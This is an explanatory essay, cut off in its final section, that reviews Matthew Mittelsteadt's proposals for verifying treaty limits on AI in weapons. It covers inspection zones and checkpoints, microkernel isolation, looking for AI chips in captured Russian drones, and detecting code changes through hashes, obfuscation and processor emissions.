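# Matthew Mittelsteadt's proposals for verifying limits on military AI

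## The problem the report set out to solve

Arms control verification means checking whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. Inspectors count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, then compare the results with what a government has declared. Many governments now want international rules on what artificial intelligence (AI) may do in weapons, but inspectors would have much less evidence to check compliance with such rules. The same drone can fire on a pilot's command or a program's, depending on its software.

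In *AI Verification*, Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed several ways to verify limits on military AI. He was then an AI policy fellow at Syracuse University's Institute for Security Policy and Law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the report in February 2021 for officials who oversee military AI or negotiate over it. Mittelsteadt started by complaining that discussion of AI arms control had "sputtered", partly because nobody had practical means of checking compliance.

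That diagnosis is open to some doubt, because governments often sign arms control agreements that nobody can check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each one provides. Under the strictest kind, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. Under weaker kinds, states report on themselves or only consult when somebody raises a concern. The most common arrangement, found in nearly 40% of the agreements, is no oversight. The 1990s had the most new agreements with independent verification, at 17, and the 2000s had none. New START, which let the United States and Russia monitor each other's nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

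Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to politics. They argue that states accept inspectors when they trust each other somewhat and have a lot to lose from undetected cheating. If they are right, better tools alone will not produce a treaty, but they could still matter to a government that wants one and fears that its rivals would cheat.

### The question, narrowed

Mittelsteadt defines AI verification as "determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with treaty obligations", but software engineers use the word to mean checking that a program behaves as its designers intended. An autonomous targeting program might work as intended and still break a treaty that reserves targeting for people.

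Much of the debate about such treaties concerns keeping a human "in the loop". This means that AI may fly the aircraft, search the ground and even suggest a target, but a person must make the decision to use force. That decision is Mittelsteadt's main example of a critical function, his loose term for any function that regulators believe a human should control.

Training builds an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, example by example, until the model's outputs are good enough. Inference is running the finished model on new data, such as frames from a drone's camera. Training normally takes place in a data centre long before the drone flies, and the drone itself performs only inference. Someone inspecting the drone is therefore looking for signs of inference, so Mittelsteadt treats the chips that perform it as the ones that matter.

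Mittelsteadt then narrows the subject to a question an inspector might answer, which is whether a mechanical system, such as a military drone, contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could command. The inspector examines what the AI could control rather than watching how the weapon behaves. A drone fails the check if its AI has an open path to the trigger, even if that AI has never fired a shot.

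Mittelsteadt chose this question because it fits the rules that campaigners and governments most often propose, such as requiring a human decision before any use of force or banning AI control of certain systems. He does not cover demonstrations that a system is safe and controllable, rules on how thoroughly states must test their weapons, or the spread of informal norms, but he recommends that others study them.

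Mittelsteadt asks whether a human gives the order, which leaves out how well that human understands the order and any AI that only advises. A strike in 2026 shows why this omission matters. On 28 February a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that traced the likely cause to stale data in the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform that the Pentagon uses. The data still classified the school as a military compound, and the people in the chain of command deferred to the system. Inspectors checking the missile for AI control of the trigger would have found none.

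### Three obstacles and the case for full access

Even the narrowed question is hard, and Mittelsteadt gives three reasons: complexity, invisibility and secrecy.

Military software is long and hard for outsiders to follow, and machine learning makes this worse. An inspector can read a rule that an engineer has written in ordinary code, such as "fire only if the operator has pressed the switch", but a trained model's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and reading them reveals very little about what the model will do. Mittelsteadt writes that not even the most talented engineers can decipher such software. He puts this strongly, since researchers can extract some information from trained models. They still cannot read a model line by line, as an inspection would require.

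AI also leaves no obvious physical trace. A plant that enriches uranium has halls of centrifuges and needs uranium. No standard list of ingredients exists for AI, because each system combines its own sensors, communications links and semiconductors. Watching the weapon from outside helps little, since the same manoeuvre may come from a pilot or from a program. The making of AI is hard to spot as well. (Mittelsteadt's proposal to look for AI chips inside a weapon is an attempt to find the missing trace.)

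States and companies that compete over AI guard their algorithms closely and have good reason not to disclose even which of their systems contain AI. Inspecting a front-line drone's software to verify limits on its AI would expose what its owner most wants to hide.

These obstacles make verification nearly impossible if one also assumes that inspectors must treat a weapon as a single block. Mittelsteadt attributes to many experts the view that verification requires access to all of a system's software, citing Mark Gubrud's "Can an Autonomous Weapons Ban Be Verified?", which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published in 2014. On this view, an inspector who read nearly all of a drone's code and found no AI would have established nothing, because the unread remainder could still hold a program that controls the trigger. But no government is likely to permit a full reading,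 and if one did, there would be too much code for anyone to get through or fully understand.

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors do not need to examine a whole weapon to verify limits on its AI. A drone, for example, consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting, firing and so on, usually directed by an operating system. If AI matters only where it can reach a critical function, inspectors need to examine only the subsystems that carry out that function and the source of their instructions. They leave the rest closed and presume that it contains AI. The scheme depends on whether engineers can separate a real weapon's parts cleanly enough to inspect some and leave the others closed.

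### How good verification has to be

Spoofing, Mittelsteadt's word for any method of deceiving inspectors in order to pursue illicit AI activity, could defeat any of these checks. He assumes that a state with enough will and money will find a way to do this, so he aims for effective verification rather than perfect detection. He takes his standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, whom a Senate committee quoted in its 1996 report on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nitze considered verification effective if it exposes any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

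This standard is much easier to meet than catching every breach. A single altered drone doesn't change the balance of power, so inspectors can miss it without failing. They need to catch violations big enough to matter, and bigger violations offer more chances of discovery. In a hypothetical case, a state secretly gives AI control of the trigger in 50 drones, and inspecting any one of them has only a 10% chance of exposing the change. If inspectors examine all 50 and the results are independent, the chance that they find nothing is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

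This calculation overstates the tool's chance of catching a violation, however, because it treats each inspection as independent. Fifty drones of the same model run the same software, so a trick that fools the inspector once will probably work on all fifty. In the worst case, the chance of discovery stays at 10% however many drones the state converts. Nitze's standard is easier for an unreliable tool to meet when its failures are random, but not when the same method of cheating works every time.

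Violations are also hard to detect in time. A state that breaks a missile treaty has to build missiles, which takes long enough for others to notice and respond, but new software can reach a fleet far sooner. Mittelsteadt accepts that a state could change a system's code immediately after an inspection and give AI control of a critical function, so he adds tools for detecting later changes, including fingerprints of the code, deliberately scrambled code and sensors that pick up a computer's stray emissions.

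Mittelsteadt also argues that verification can discourage cheating even when it falls short of Nitze's standard, as long as a potential cheat lacks "certainty about the likelihood of discovery", a phrase he takes from a publication of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. A government that cannot tell whether a sensor would catch it may decide not to take the risk. This is sensible, and tax audits deter people in the same way, but the test is very easy to pass because almost any tool creates some uncertainty. It also does not account for the danger that a weak check may falsely reassure the honest party.

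Mittelsteadt claims that the mechanisms have the potential to support a verification regime, but not that they work. He calls the report "a list of possibilities, not answers", and it describes no prototype or trial of his own. He uses the word "theoretical" for two of the devices, one that would broadcast fingerprints of a weapon's code and one that would monitor its emissions. He thinks it highly likely that current weapon designs could not easily accommodate his inspection scheme. The summary on CSET's page includes one firmer claim, that a system as a whole complies once inspectors have verified that the chosen subsystems are free from AI control. But it ends by leaving open whether the mechanisms are technically viable and practical in operation.

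His recommendations match this modest claim. He wants engineers to study how to separate a weapon's subsystems and how much doing so would reduce speed and security. He also wants research on how much can be learned from a computer's emissions, and he wants the United States to do all this work with foreign partners, because other governments are unlikely to trust an inspection method if they had no part in the research behind it.

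### Where the treaty talks stand

As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons for such methods to verify. The main forum for discussing one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement with 128 parties that decides by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, had backed negotiations based on the group's text by 4 September 2026. The group adopted its final report the same day. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start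 negotiations.

The report contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording covers much looser arrangements. One sensor may supply the data, a computer elsewhere may pick the target, and a third unit may fire. These roles may change with circumstances, so what counts as the weapon is not fixed in advance. Mittelsteadt asks about inspecting a machine such as a drone, but in such a network the AI that makes the decision may be somewhere else.

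The parties took up the report at a Review Conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported for Reuters that they pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years and left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) likewise reported that a majority favoured a binding agreement and that the countries with the technology were reluctant.

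Some observers would rather leave the consensus forum. Wan and colleagues recommend the process that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which a coalition of willing states set a deadline and allowed voting. The convention gathered 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. That is a serious drawback for verification, because inspectors have no right to enter the arsenals of states that never joined.

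The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, also contains no provision for inspections. It leaves every check to the state that owns the weapon and gives outside bodies no right of access. States should review the legality of their own systems, review them again after significant modifications, and test them in realistic simulations. They must have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the law of war. The draft encourages them to voluntarily share their legal review practices, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

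A later draft, from July 2026, drew a detailed response from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the provisions that states must keep, among them human judgement and control, testing, and requirements that a weapon's functioning be predictable and traceable. It also proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither the list nor the additions include inspections.

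## Inspecting a weapon for AI control

Each of a drone's subsystems usually runs its own programs, and Mittelsteadt's inspection scheme takes advantage of this. Some may use AI, while others are ordinary code. The operating system coordinates them by allocating memory and processor time and passing messages between them. Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone, which contains an AI assistant, Siri, alongside many programs that use no AI. He imagines Apple would much rather show an inspector the code of its flashlight app than that of the whole phone.

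Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, states would agree in advance which subsystems to open. An open subsystem is a verification zone, where inspectors can examine code or hardware to see what the subsystem contains and where its instructions come from. Everything else is a quarantine zone, which inspectors presume to contain AI even if it doesn't. Mittelsteadt puts the operating system in quarantine because he thinks states are unlikely to reveal it. He advises states to open as few subsystems as the treaty's purpose allows, and he expects engineers to keep top-secret technology out of any part they know inspectors will see.

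### Tracing the order to fire

Suppose a treaty requires a human to control every use of force, and an inspector wants to check a drone that carries missiles. The weapon-release subsystem, which launches the missiles, becomes a verification zone. The fuel system stays closed to the inspector because it plays no part in launching them.

The inspector first reads the release subsystem's code. If AI in that code can launch a missile, the drone fails. If the code contains no AI, the inspector traces each input to its source. If a closed subsystem can send a launch order, the inspector cannot certify the drone. This doesn't prove cheating, since the closed subsystem may contain only ordinary code, but under the scheme the owner has to show that it does. If launch orders can come only from open subsystems without AI, the inspector may conclude that AI does not control the use of force.

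A real case would be harder than Mittelsteadt's example, which leaves out the radio. The pilot usually sits on the ground, so the order to fire arrives through the drone's communications equipment, which a military will probably want to keep closed to inspectors. AI in that equipment could forge an order. Authentication, which Mittelsteadt suggests for links inside the weapon, would help here too. The pilot's control station would digitally sign each order with a secret key, and the release subsystem would check the signature. The radio could still lose, delay or repeat an order, but it could not forge one. To prevent repeats, each order would need a number that the release subsystem accepts only once.

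### Keeping the zones apart

The simplest barrier is an air gap, where two subsystems have no physical way to communicate. AI in a navigation computer cannot fire a missile if no wire or radio link connects the two. But an air gap also blocks useful information, such as the target coordinates a guided missile may need from that computer.

Mittelsteadt's alternative is a verification checkpoint, an interface between a verification zone and the rest of the weapon that accepts only approved instructions from approved sources. Every instruction has to pass through it, so inspectors can focus on one piece of code, which he expects to be short and simple enough to understand. This may slow the weapon down, and he leaves policymakers to decide whether the transparency is worth the loss of speed.

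A strict checkpoint might accept instructions only from a chosen human source. Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur" checkpoint, which allows different instructions from different sources. It could let AI in a closed navigation subsystem send target coordinates but stop the same AI from sending the order to fire.

However, a software checkpoint is only as trustworthy as the operating system it runs on. The operating system decides which programs run, which parts of memory they can change and which messages reach them. A closed operating system could alter the checkpoint's memory while the weapon is running, or deliver an order by a route that bypasses the checkpoint. An inspector could read all of the checkpoint's code and still not detect either one. Mittelsteadt's scheme therefore needs something other than the closed operating system to enforce the separation.

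### Isolation in real aircraft

Engineers have built such a thing to protect vehicles from hackers, in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They used formal methods, proving mathematically that software has certain properties instead of relying on tests alone. According to DARPA (2025), a team of friendly attackers could take over the systems remotely when the project started. The defenders began with a hobbyist quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code.

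They ran the new software on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a minimal operating system core that controls which memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. Fisher describes in *Formal Methods at Scale* how the team divided the vehicle's mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on Linux. The attackers installed their own code there. The researchers proved that the system was protected against malformed messages and messages without valid authentication, and that the vehicle would act on the authenticated messages it received.

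According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers at the DEF CON security conference could still break into the quadcopter's camera software but could not move from there to its command functions. The programme also tested attacks on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports in-flight attacks through rogue camera software and through a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA put two test pilots on board for the final experiment, and they could not tell any difference in how the protected version flew, which is some evidence that checkpoints would not make a weapon sluggish.

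HACMS is the best evidence that Mittelsteadt's quarantine zones could work. Its camera software, a closed program full of hostile code, shared a computer with the critical functions but could not reach them. In Mittelsteadt's design, an AI program would take the camera software's place. A team in a later programme, PROVERS, came even closer to that design. According to a summary on the seL4 project's website, the team ran unmodified software for coordinating groups of autonomous drones inside a virtual machine, a sealed imitation of a computer, and the microkernel controlled everything that went in or out. The system completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation connected to real hardware rather than in the air.

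This also suggests a way to inspect a weapon whose operating system is closed. A state could keep its operating system secret inside one partition and open only the microkernel and the checkpoint to inspection. Showing seL4 would reveal little, because its code has been public since July 2014, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that worked on seL4 for HACMS.

But in an arms inspection, the drone's owner may want to defeat the kernel's isolation. Inspectors would have to confirm that the drone runs the proved kernel, that its settings permit no extra channel and that the hardware offers no way around it. HACMS did not test any of this, because the aircraft's owner wanted the isolation to hold and nobody on the defending side had a reason to cheat.

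### The person at the other end

Even a perfect checkpoint can establish only that an order came from the pilot's station. A program in that station could send the same signed message as a person. Mittelsteadt's rule covers this case by requiring instructions to come from an open zone without AI, but inspectors would then also have to open the station and any other system that could send orders through it.

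Russia's Orion drone shows why inspectors would need to examine the ground equipment as well as the aircraft. Its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, claims to use AI in the operator's workstation to help manage missions and process sensor data. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists examined recovered Orions and found that they lacked the advanced computers onboard AI typically requires. It isn't clear how much of the workstation's AI is in service, but an inspector who examined only the aircraft could not find it. Security researchers face the same difficulty, because hackers can attack the ground station or the drone's own software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor et al., 2025) notes that earlier defences could cope with either being compromised, but not both at once. Its own defence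 combines the seL4 microkernel with software that monitors the drone as it runs.

If the circuit that signs an order to fire worked only when a person pressed a physical switch, inspectors could examine the switch and its small signing device and leave the rest of the station closed.

Inspectors still would not know how much thought an operator gave to pressing the button. A centaur checkpoint allows AI to propose the target, and an operator with a few seconds to respond may approve whatever appears on the screen. Humans also deferred to stale data before the Minab strike. In such a case, inspectors would correctly conclude that a human gave the order. But whether the operator had the time and information to refuse depends on training, workload and rules of engagement, which inspectors cannot learn about from the weapon-release subsystem.

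Drones that destroy themselves on impact cause a different problem because they have no missile to release, so steering into the target is itself the use of force. Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia's newest jet drone* describes how the operator of a Russian Geran-4 Seeker picks out a ship and locks the drone onto it, after which machine-vision software flies the final approach. A person has chosen the ship, but AI is steering when the drone hits. To verify such a weapon, inspectors would have to open its camera, guidance and flight controls, which make up much of the drone and include the parts its owner most wants to hide. A centaur checkpoint is little use here, since accepting AI's coordinates and flying to them already amounts to an attack. An open arming circuit, which kept the warhead inert until a person sent a signal, might help, but it would rule out drones that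 fly without a radio.

### Looking for AI chips

States that won't let inspectors read their software could let them look at the hardware instead. Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether a weapon, or just a critical subsystem, contains AI chips. This is less intrusive because nobody can read a chip's design with the naked eye, whereas reading a program reveals how it works.

AI chips suit the arithmetic used in inference. In a typical layer of a neural network, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by numbers fixed during training, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can need a million multiplications. The outputs in a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip with many small multiply-and-add circuits can work on far more of them at once than an ordinary central processing unit (CPU) can. AI chips also save time by using less precise numbers, which are often good enough for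 a neural network, and by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it. This speed helps a drone that has to interpret each camera frame before the next one arrives.

Mittelsteadt thinks AI probably does not control a release subsystem that has no AI chip and no connection to a subsystem that might have one. He calls this check "blunt" and recommends it as a "first pass" before inspectors look more closely at suspicious weapons. He admits that CPUs can also run AI, usually more slowly, and may be enough for small drones, but he expects large drones and expensive autonomous weapons to need the speed of AI chips. He argues that regulators may not need to worry about a weapon whose CPU is too slow to make it a real threat.

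To show that AI chips were becoming a reliable sign of AI, Mittelsteadt cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. He wrote that within five years, 70% of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a particular job. The original forecast was narrower. In *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, Batra, Jacobson and colleagues (2018) expected that by 2025 ASICs would have about 70% of the market for inference at the "edge", meaning inside devices such as cars, and graphics processors another 20%. In data centres, they expected CPUs to keep 50% of the inference market and ASICs to have 40%.

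The mistake does little damage to Mittelsteadt's argument, because a drone is an edge device, and adding the graphics processors would bring AI chips' share of the edge market to about 90%. A bigger weakness is that the forecast covers commercial products such as cars, whose makers have no reason to hide AI from an inspector. A state that expects inspectors to look for AI chips has a strong reason to try running its AI on an ordinary processor.

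### What captured drones contain

Investigators have taken apart many weapons from the war in Ukraine and repeatedly found AI chips. In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence disclosed that Russia's V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module with a graphics processor (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Later that month, the agency described a new version of the Shahed-136 with the same type of module and an infrared camera (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). In November 2026, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported Jetson Orins in several types of strike weapon.

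These finds support Mittelsteadt's general point more than the forecast he used. Inspectors could recognise a Jetson, but its graphics processor is not the kind of chip that Batra and colleagues expected to dominate. The finds also cannot show what share of drones use each chip. Bondar identified 465 processors in Ukraine's database of parts from Russian drones as of January 2026, but she included every processor that could theoretically run AI. She names only a few Nvidia modules and cautions that having the hardware does not confirm that a drone operates autonomously.

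The Geran-4 is the clearest case against relying on chips. This jet drone flies at 500 km/h or faster and carries a warhead of up to 90 kg, yet its machine vision runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that costs about $50. Geran-4s have struck at least two grain ships in the port of Chornomorsk. The drone is plainly a threat, and it is larger and heavier than the small drones for which Mittelsteadt thought a CPU might be enough. By contrast, investigators have found Jetsons in Russia's Molniya drones, which are simply built from foam and plywood and originally cost about $300 each. A weapon's size and price therefore don't reliably indicate which chip it contains.

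An inspector can learn very little from a Raspberry Pi alone. Ukrainian military intelligence found one in the "tracker" of another jet drone, the Geran-3, but heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* noted that the examiners did not explain which sensors it analyses. Even a Jetson does not prove that a weapon uses AI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported one in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and wrote only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

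Investigators have reached firmer conclusions by combining the chip with other evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think it was fully autonomous. The drones they examined had cameras and Jetson modules but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the attacking group of about six transmitted no radio signals. The module in the drone that hit the station was not encrypted, so the experts could read its code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that an operator had programmed the petrol station as the destination and that the drone selected what to hit there, such as a propane tank.

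That inference depended largely on the missing antenna, and missing communications hardware mattered for the V2U as well. Bondar reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, while those from October and November had no means of external communication. The Jetson alone would not have shown that the later drones no longer had an operator. Inspectors who adopt the chip check should therefore look for radios too, although a radio would prove only that a human could take part.

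Some drones may also be able to switch between operating with and without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode", and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight while in that mode. Such a drone would contain the same chips in either mode.

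Mittelsteadt also warned that inspectors would need a way to tell AI chips from others. That has become harder because manufacturers often put neural processing units, which are circuits made for AI, on the same chip as an ordinary processor. AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Apple and dozens of other companies have brought out these units, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Key Trends Shaping the Semiconductor Industry in 2026*. If inspectors count every chip that has one as an AI chip, they will flag a lot of harmless electronics, and if they don't, they will miss AI that runs on those chips.

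### Redesign, hacking and trust

Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of many current weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly into zones, but he replies that arms control has demanded slow and expensive changes before. The United States, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still working towards a 2023 deadline for destroying its stockpile when he wrote. States could introduce zones and checkpoints gradually as they replace old weapons.

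The work HACMS took to rewrite four-fifths of a hobbyist quadcopter's code suggests that doing the same for a bomber would be a huge job. The PROVERS team avoided most of that work by enclosing existing software instead of rewriting it, and Amorim and colleagues designed their system to fit drones already in use. Timing may be the harder problem. The V2U lost its modem within about five months, so a scheme introduced only with the next generation of weapons could arrive several designs too late.

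Mittelsteadt accepts that opening parts of a weapon to inspection makes it more vulnerable to cyberattack. He answers that arms control usually involves trade-offs, and that a small loss of security in one area can bring a gain in another. He could have made a stronger case, because a barrier that keeps AI away from the trigger also stops a hacker who has broken into the camera from reaching it. The danger is that inspectors could learn about a flaw in the weapon-release code, where a single flaw could let an enemy disable the missiles or fire them. Formal proofs would reduce that danger, but only for the properties that someone has thought to prove.

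Mittelsteadt can do less about distrust between states than about any other objection. He writes that negotiations will fail unless states want an agreement and believe in the technical choices behind it, so he recommends joint research. Engineers from rival countries could study public code such as seL4's together before anyone opens a weapon. Each government would still have to believe that the drone it inspects matches the rest of the fleet.

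## Detecting changes after an inspection

An inspector who approves a drone cannot know what software it will run afterward. To detect changes, Mittelsteadt proposes keeping a digital fingerprint of the approved code, keeping a scrambled copy of it, or monitoring stray emissions from the computer that runs it. He calls this sustained verification.

Fingerprints and scrambling come from anti-tamper technology, which militaries use to stop outsiders from studying or altering their software. The US Department of Defense wants tampering to take so long that the technology is a generation out of date by the time an attacker succeeds. In an arms inspection, however, the likely tamperer is the weapon's owner, who wrote the code and can spend as much time alone with the weapon as it likes.

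### Fingerprints of the code

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Mittelsteadt ran the King James text of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, through a common hash function, SHA-256, and got 64 characters, which encode 256 bits. A drone's entire code would also produce a 64-character hash.

Mittelsteadt lists five properties that an inspector needs in a hash function. The same input always gives the same hash, and computing it is quick. The input is hard to work out from the hash. In practice, no two inputs share a hash. A tiny change to the input, such as one altered letter, gives a completely different hash, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect.

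After approving a drone, the inspector hashes its code, or only the code of a verification zone, and keeps the 64-character hash rather than the software. On the next visit, the inspector hashes the code again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the code. This method has a small secrecy weakness, because anyone who correctly guesses the code can confirm the guess by hashing it. The owner can prevent this by storing a long secret random number with the code and hashing both together.

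Cheating is harder if it starts after the inspection. Once inspectors have a hash on file, a state needs to find different code that matches it, which takes about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts with SHA-256. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives a lower figure for long inputs, and its formula yields about 2<sup>232</sup> for a one-gigabyte program. But before the inspection, a state can generate many variants of an innocent program and a forbidden one until one of each shares a hash. This is called a collision, and it takes only about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Since the owner writes the code, inspectors should judge a hash function by this lower number. Even then, a machine that computed a trillion trillion hashes a second would need about 11 million years, so Mittelsteadt understates the difficulty when he writes that fooling the best functions might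 take decades.

These figures assume that nobody finds a flaw in the hash function. Mittelsteadt considers a flaw immensely improbable and points to Bitcoin, which relies on hashing and would make anyone who broke it rich. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bitcoin mostly rewards finding inputs whose hashes meet a target, not finding collisions. In SHA-1, an older function, collision resistance was the first protection to fail. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and now rates its collision resistance at less than 80 bits, but still gives it the full 160 bits against attempts to match a given hash. A treaty could use SHA-512, for which finding a collision takes about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, and name a replacement in advance.

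New attacks may also come faster now that AI can look for them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards builds digital signatures out of hash functions and can use SHA-256, so this is mildly reassuring about SHA-256. But the designers of those signatures took care not to rely on collisions being hard to find, so the standard could be unaffected even if SHA-256 collisions had become easier to find.

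Hashing the wrong code is a much easier way to cheat than breaking the hash function. If the drone's own computer does the hashing, a dishonest owner can keep the approved code in one part of the memory and run different code from another. When inspectors ask for a hash, the computer reads the approved copy and gives the correct answer. Inspectors could send a fresh random number for the computer to include in each hash. This would stop it from replaying an old answer, but it could still hash the approved copy. Inspectors need a reading device that they trust, connected directly to the memory from which the processor runs. The owner has to trust the device too, since anything that can read all of a weapon's software could also leak it.

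Mittelsteadt also imagines fitting the weapon with a "hashing device", which would hash its code from time to time and broadcast the result to an observer, so that inspectors could check the code between visits. He concedes that this would be somewhat invasive. Broadcasting during a mission would also reveal a drone's position, so a military would probably allow broadcasts only at base. The military could then load the approved code for each broadcast and replace it before take-off.

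Hashing causes trouble even when everyone is honest, because after every legitimate update the code no longer matches its recorded hash. Because of the avalanche effect, correcting a typing error changes the hash as thoroughly as adding a program that lets AI fire the weapon. Inspectors would have to examine the new code each time and record a new hash. This is more practical for a weapon-release subsystem, whose code should seldom change, than for a whole drone. Inspectors would also have to decide what to hash. Maps and flight plans change before every mission, so a treaty might exempt data files. But a trained model is largely a file of numbers, so a careless exemption could allow AI to be added without changing the hash.

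### Scrambled copies

Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand it by reading it. Inspectors could keep a copy of a drone's obfuscated code and compare it, character by character, with the code they find on a later visit. Mittelsteadt sees an advantage over hashing, since comparing the full code avoids collisions.

Obfuscation has only a small advantage over hashing, since collisions are so hard to find, and it creates serious risks for the owner. The inspector leaves with a working program, which a rival could run to learn what functions the weapon has or search for vulnerabilities. Mittelsteadt acknowledges both dangers and thinks obfuscation is probably less secure than hashing for now. Inspectors also can't tell from obfuscated code whether it contains AI, so they would need to read the original and then watch the owner obfuscate it.

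If a hash function fails, the owner can cheat unnoticed. If obfuscation fails, the comparison still works, but the inspectors' government can read the weapon's software. This was the likely outcome at the time, since Mittelsteadt cites a DARPA estimate that breaking the best obfuscation techniques took about a day's effort. DARPA was trying to develop stronger ones through its SafeWare programme, which he describes as a "moonshot".

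Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscation method can turn every program into a true black box, which reveals nothing except its outputs for given inputs. Cryptographers therefore pursue a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell from an obfuscated program which of the two it came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve the goal using assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Researchers have since reduced the number of assumptions.

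A hash can detect a change to code without obfuscation. The 2020 result makes it much more believable that strong obfuscation can exist, but the method is far from practical use on a drone. It combines several layers of computationally demanding cryptography and would make even small programs impractically slow. It also uses mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, which is a problem for military code that has to stay secret for decades.

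### Listening to the processor

A processor draws slightly different currents as it executes different instructions, and these changing currents give off weak radio waves known as Van Eck radiation. As in AM radio, there is a carrier wave, here the processor's regular clock signal, and the instructions vary its strength. A nearby antenna can pick up these waves.

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors, with the owner's consent, attach a sensor to a drone they have just approved. The sensor would record the patterns that the approved code emits and store them as a "dictionary". If it later picked up a pattern not in the dictionary, it would alert the inspectors, who would return to find out why. Mittelsteadt doesn't expect inspectors to reconstruct the drone's programs from these patterns, because a drone runs many programs at once, so their signals overlap, and machine code differs between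 types of processor. He sees this as a strength, because the sensor could detect a change in the software without revealing what the software was.

Emissions can reveal more than Mittelsteadt suggests. Attackers have used them to extract encryption keys. In 2024, engineers at North Carolina State University recovered the layer-by-layer structure of neural networks from the emissions of Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices. They worked in a laboratory with a probe close to the chip, which is also where an inspector's sensor would be. Inspectors might therefore be able to recognise AI as well as detect a change, but the owner would also have good reason to insist on a sensor that can transmit only an alarm.

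### The malware experiment

To show that the idea is "scientifically grounded", Mittelsteadt cites a DARPA-funded experiment that detected malware more than 99% of the time. He writes that inspectors using the same process could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

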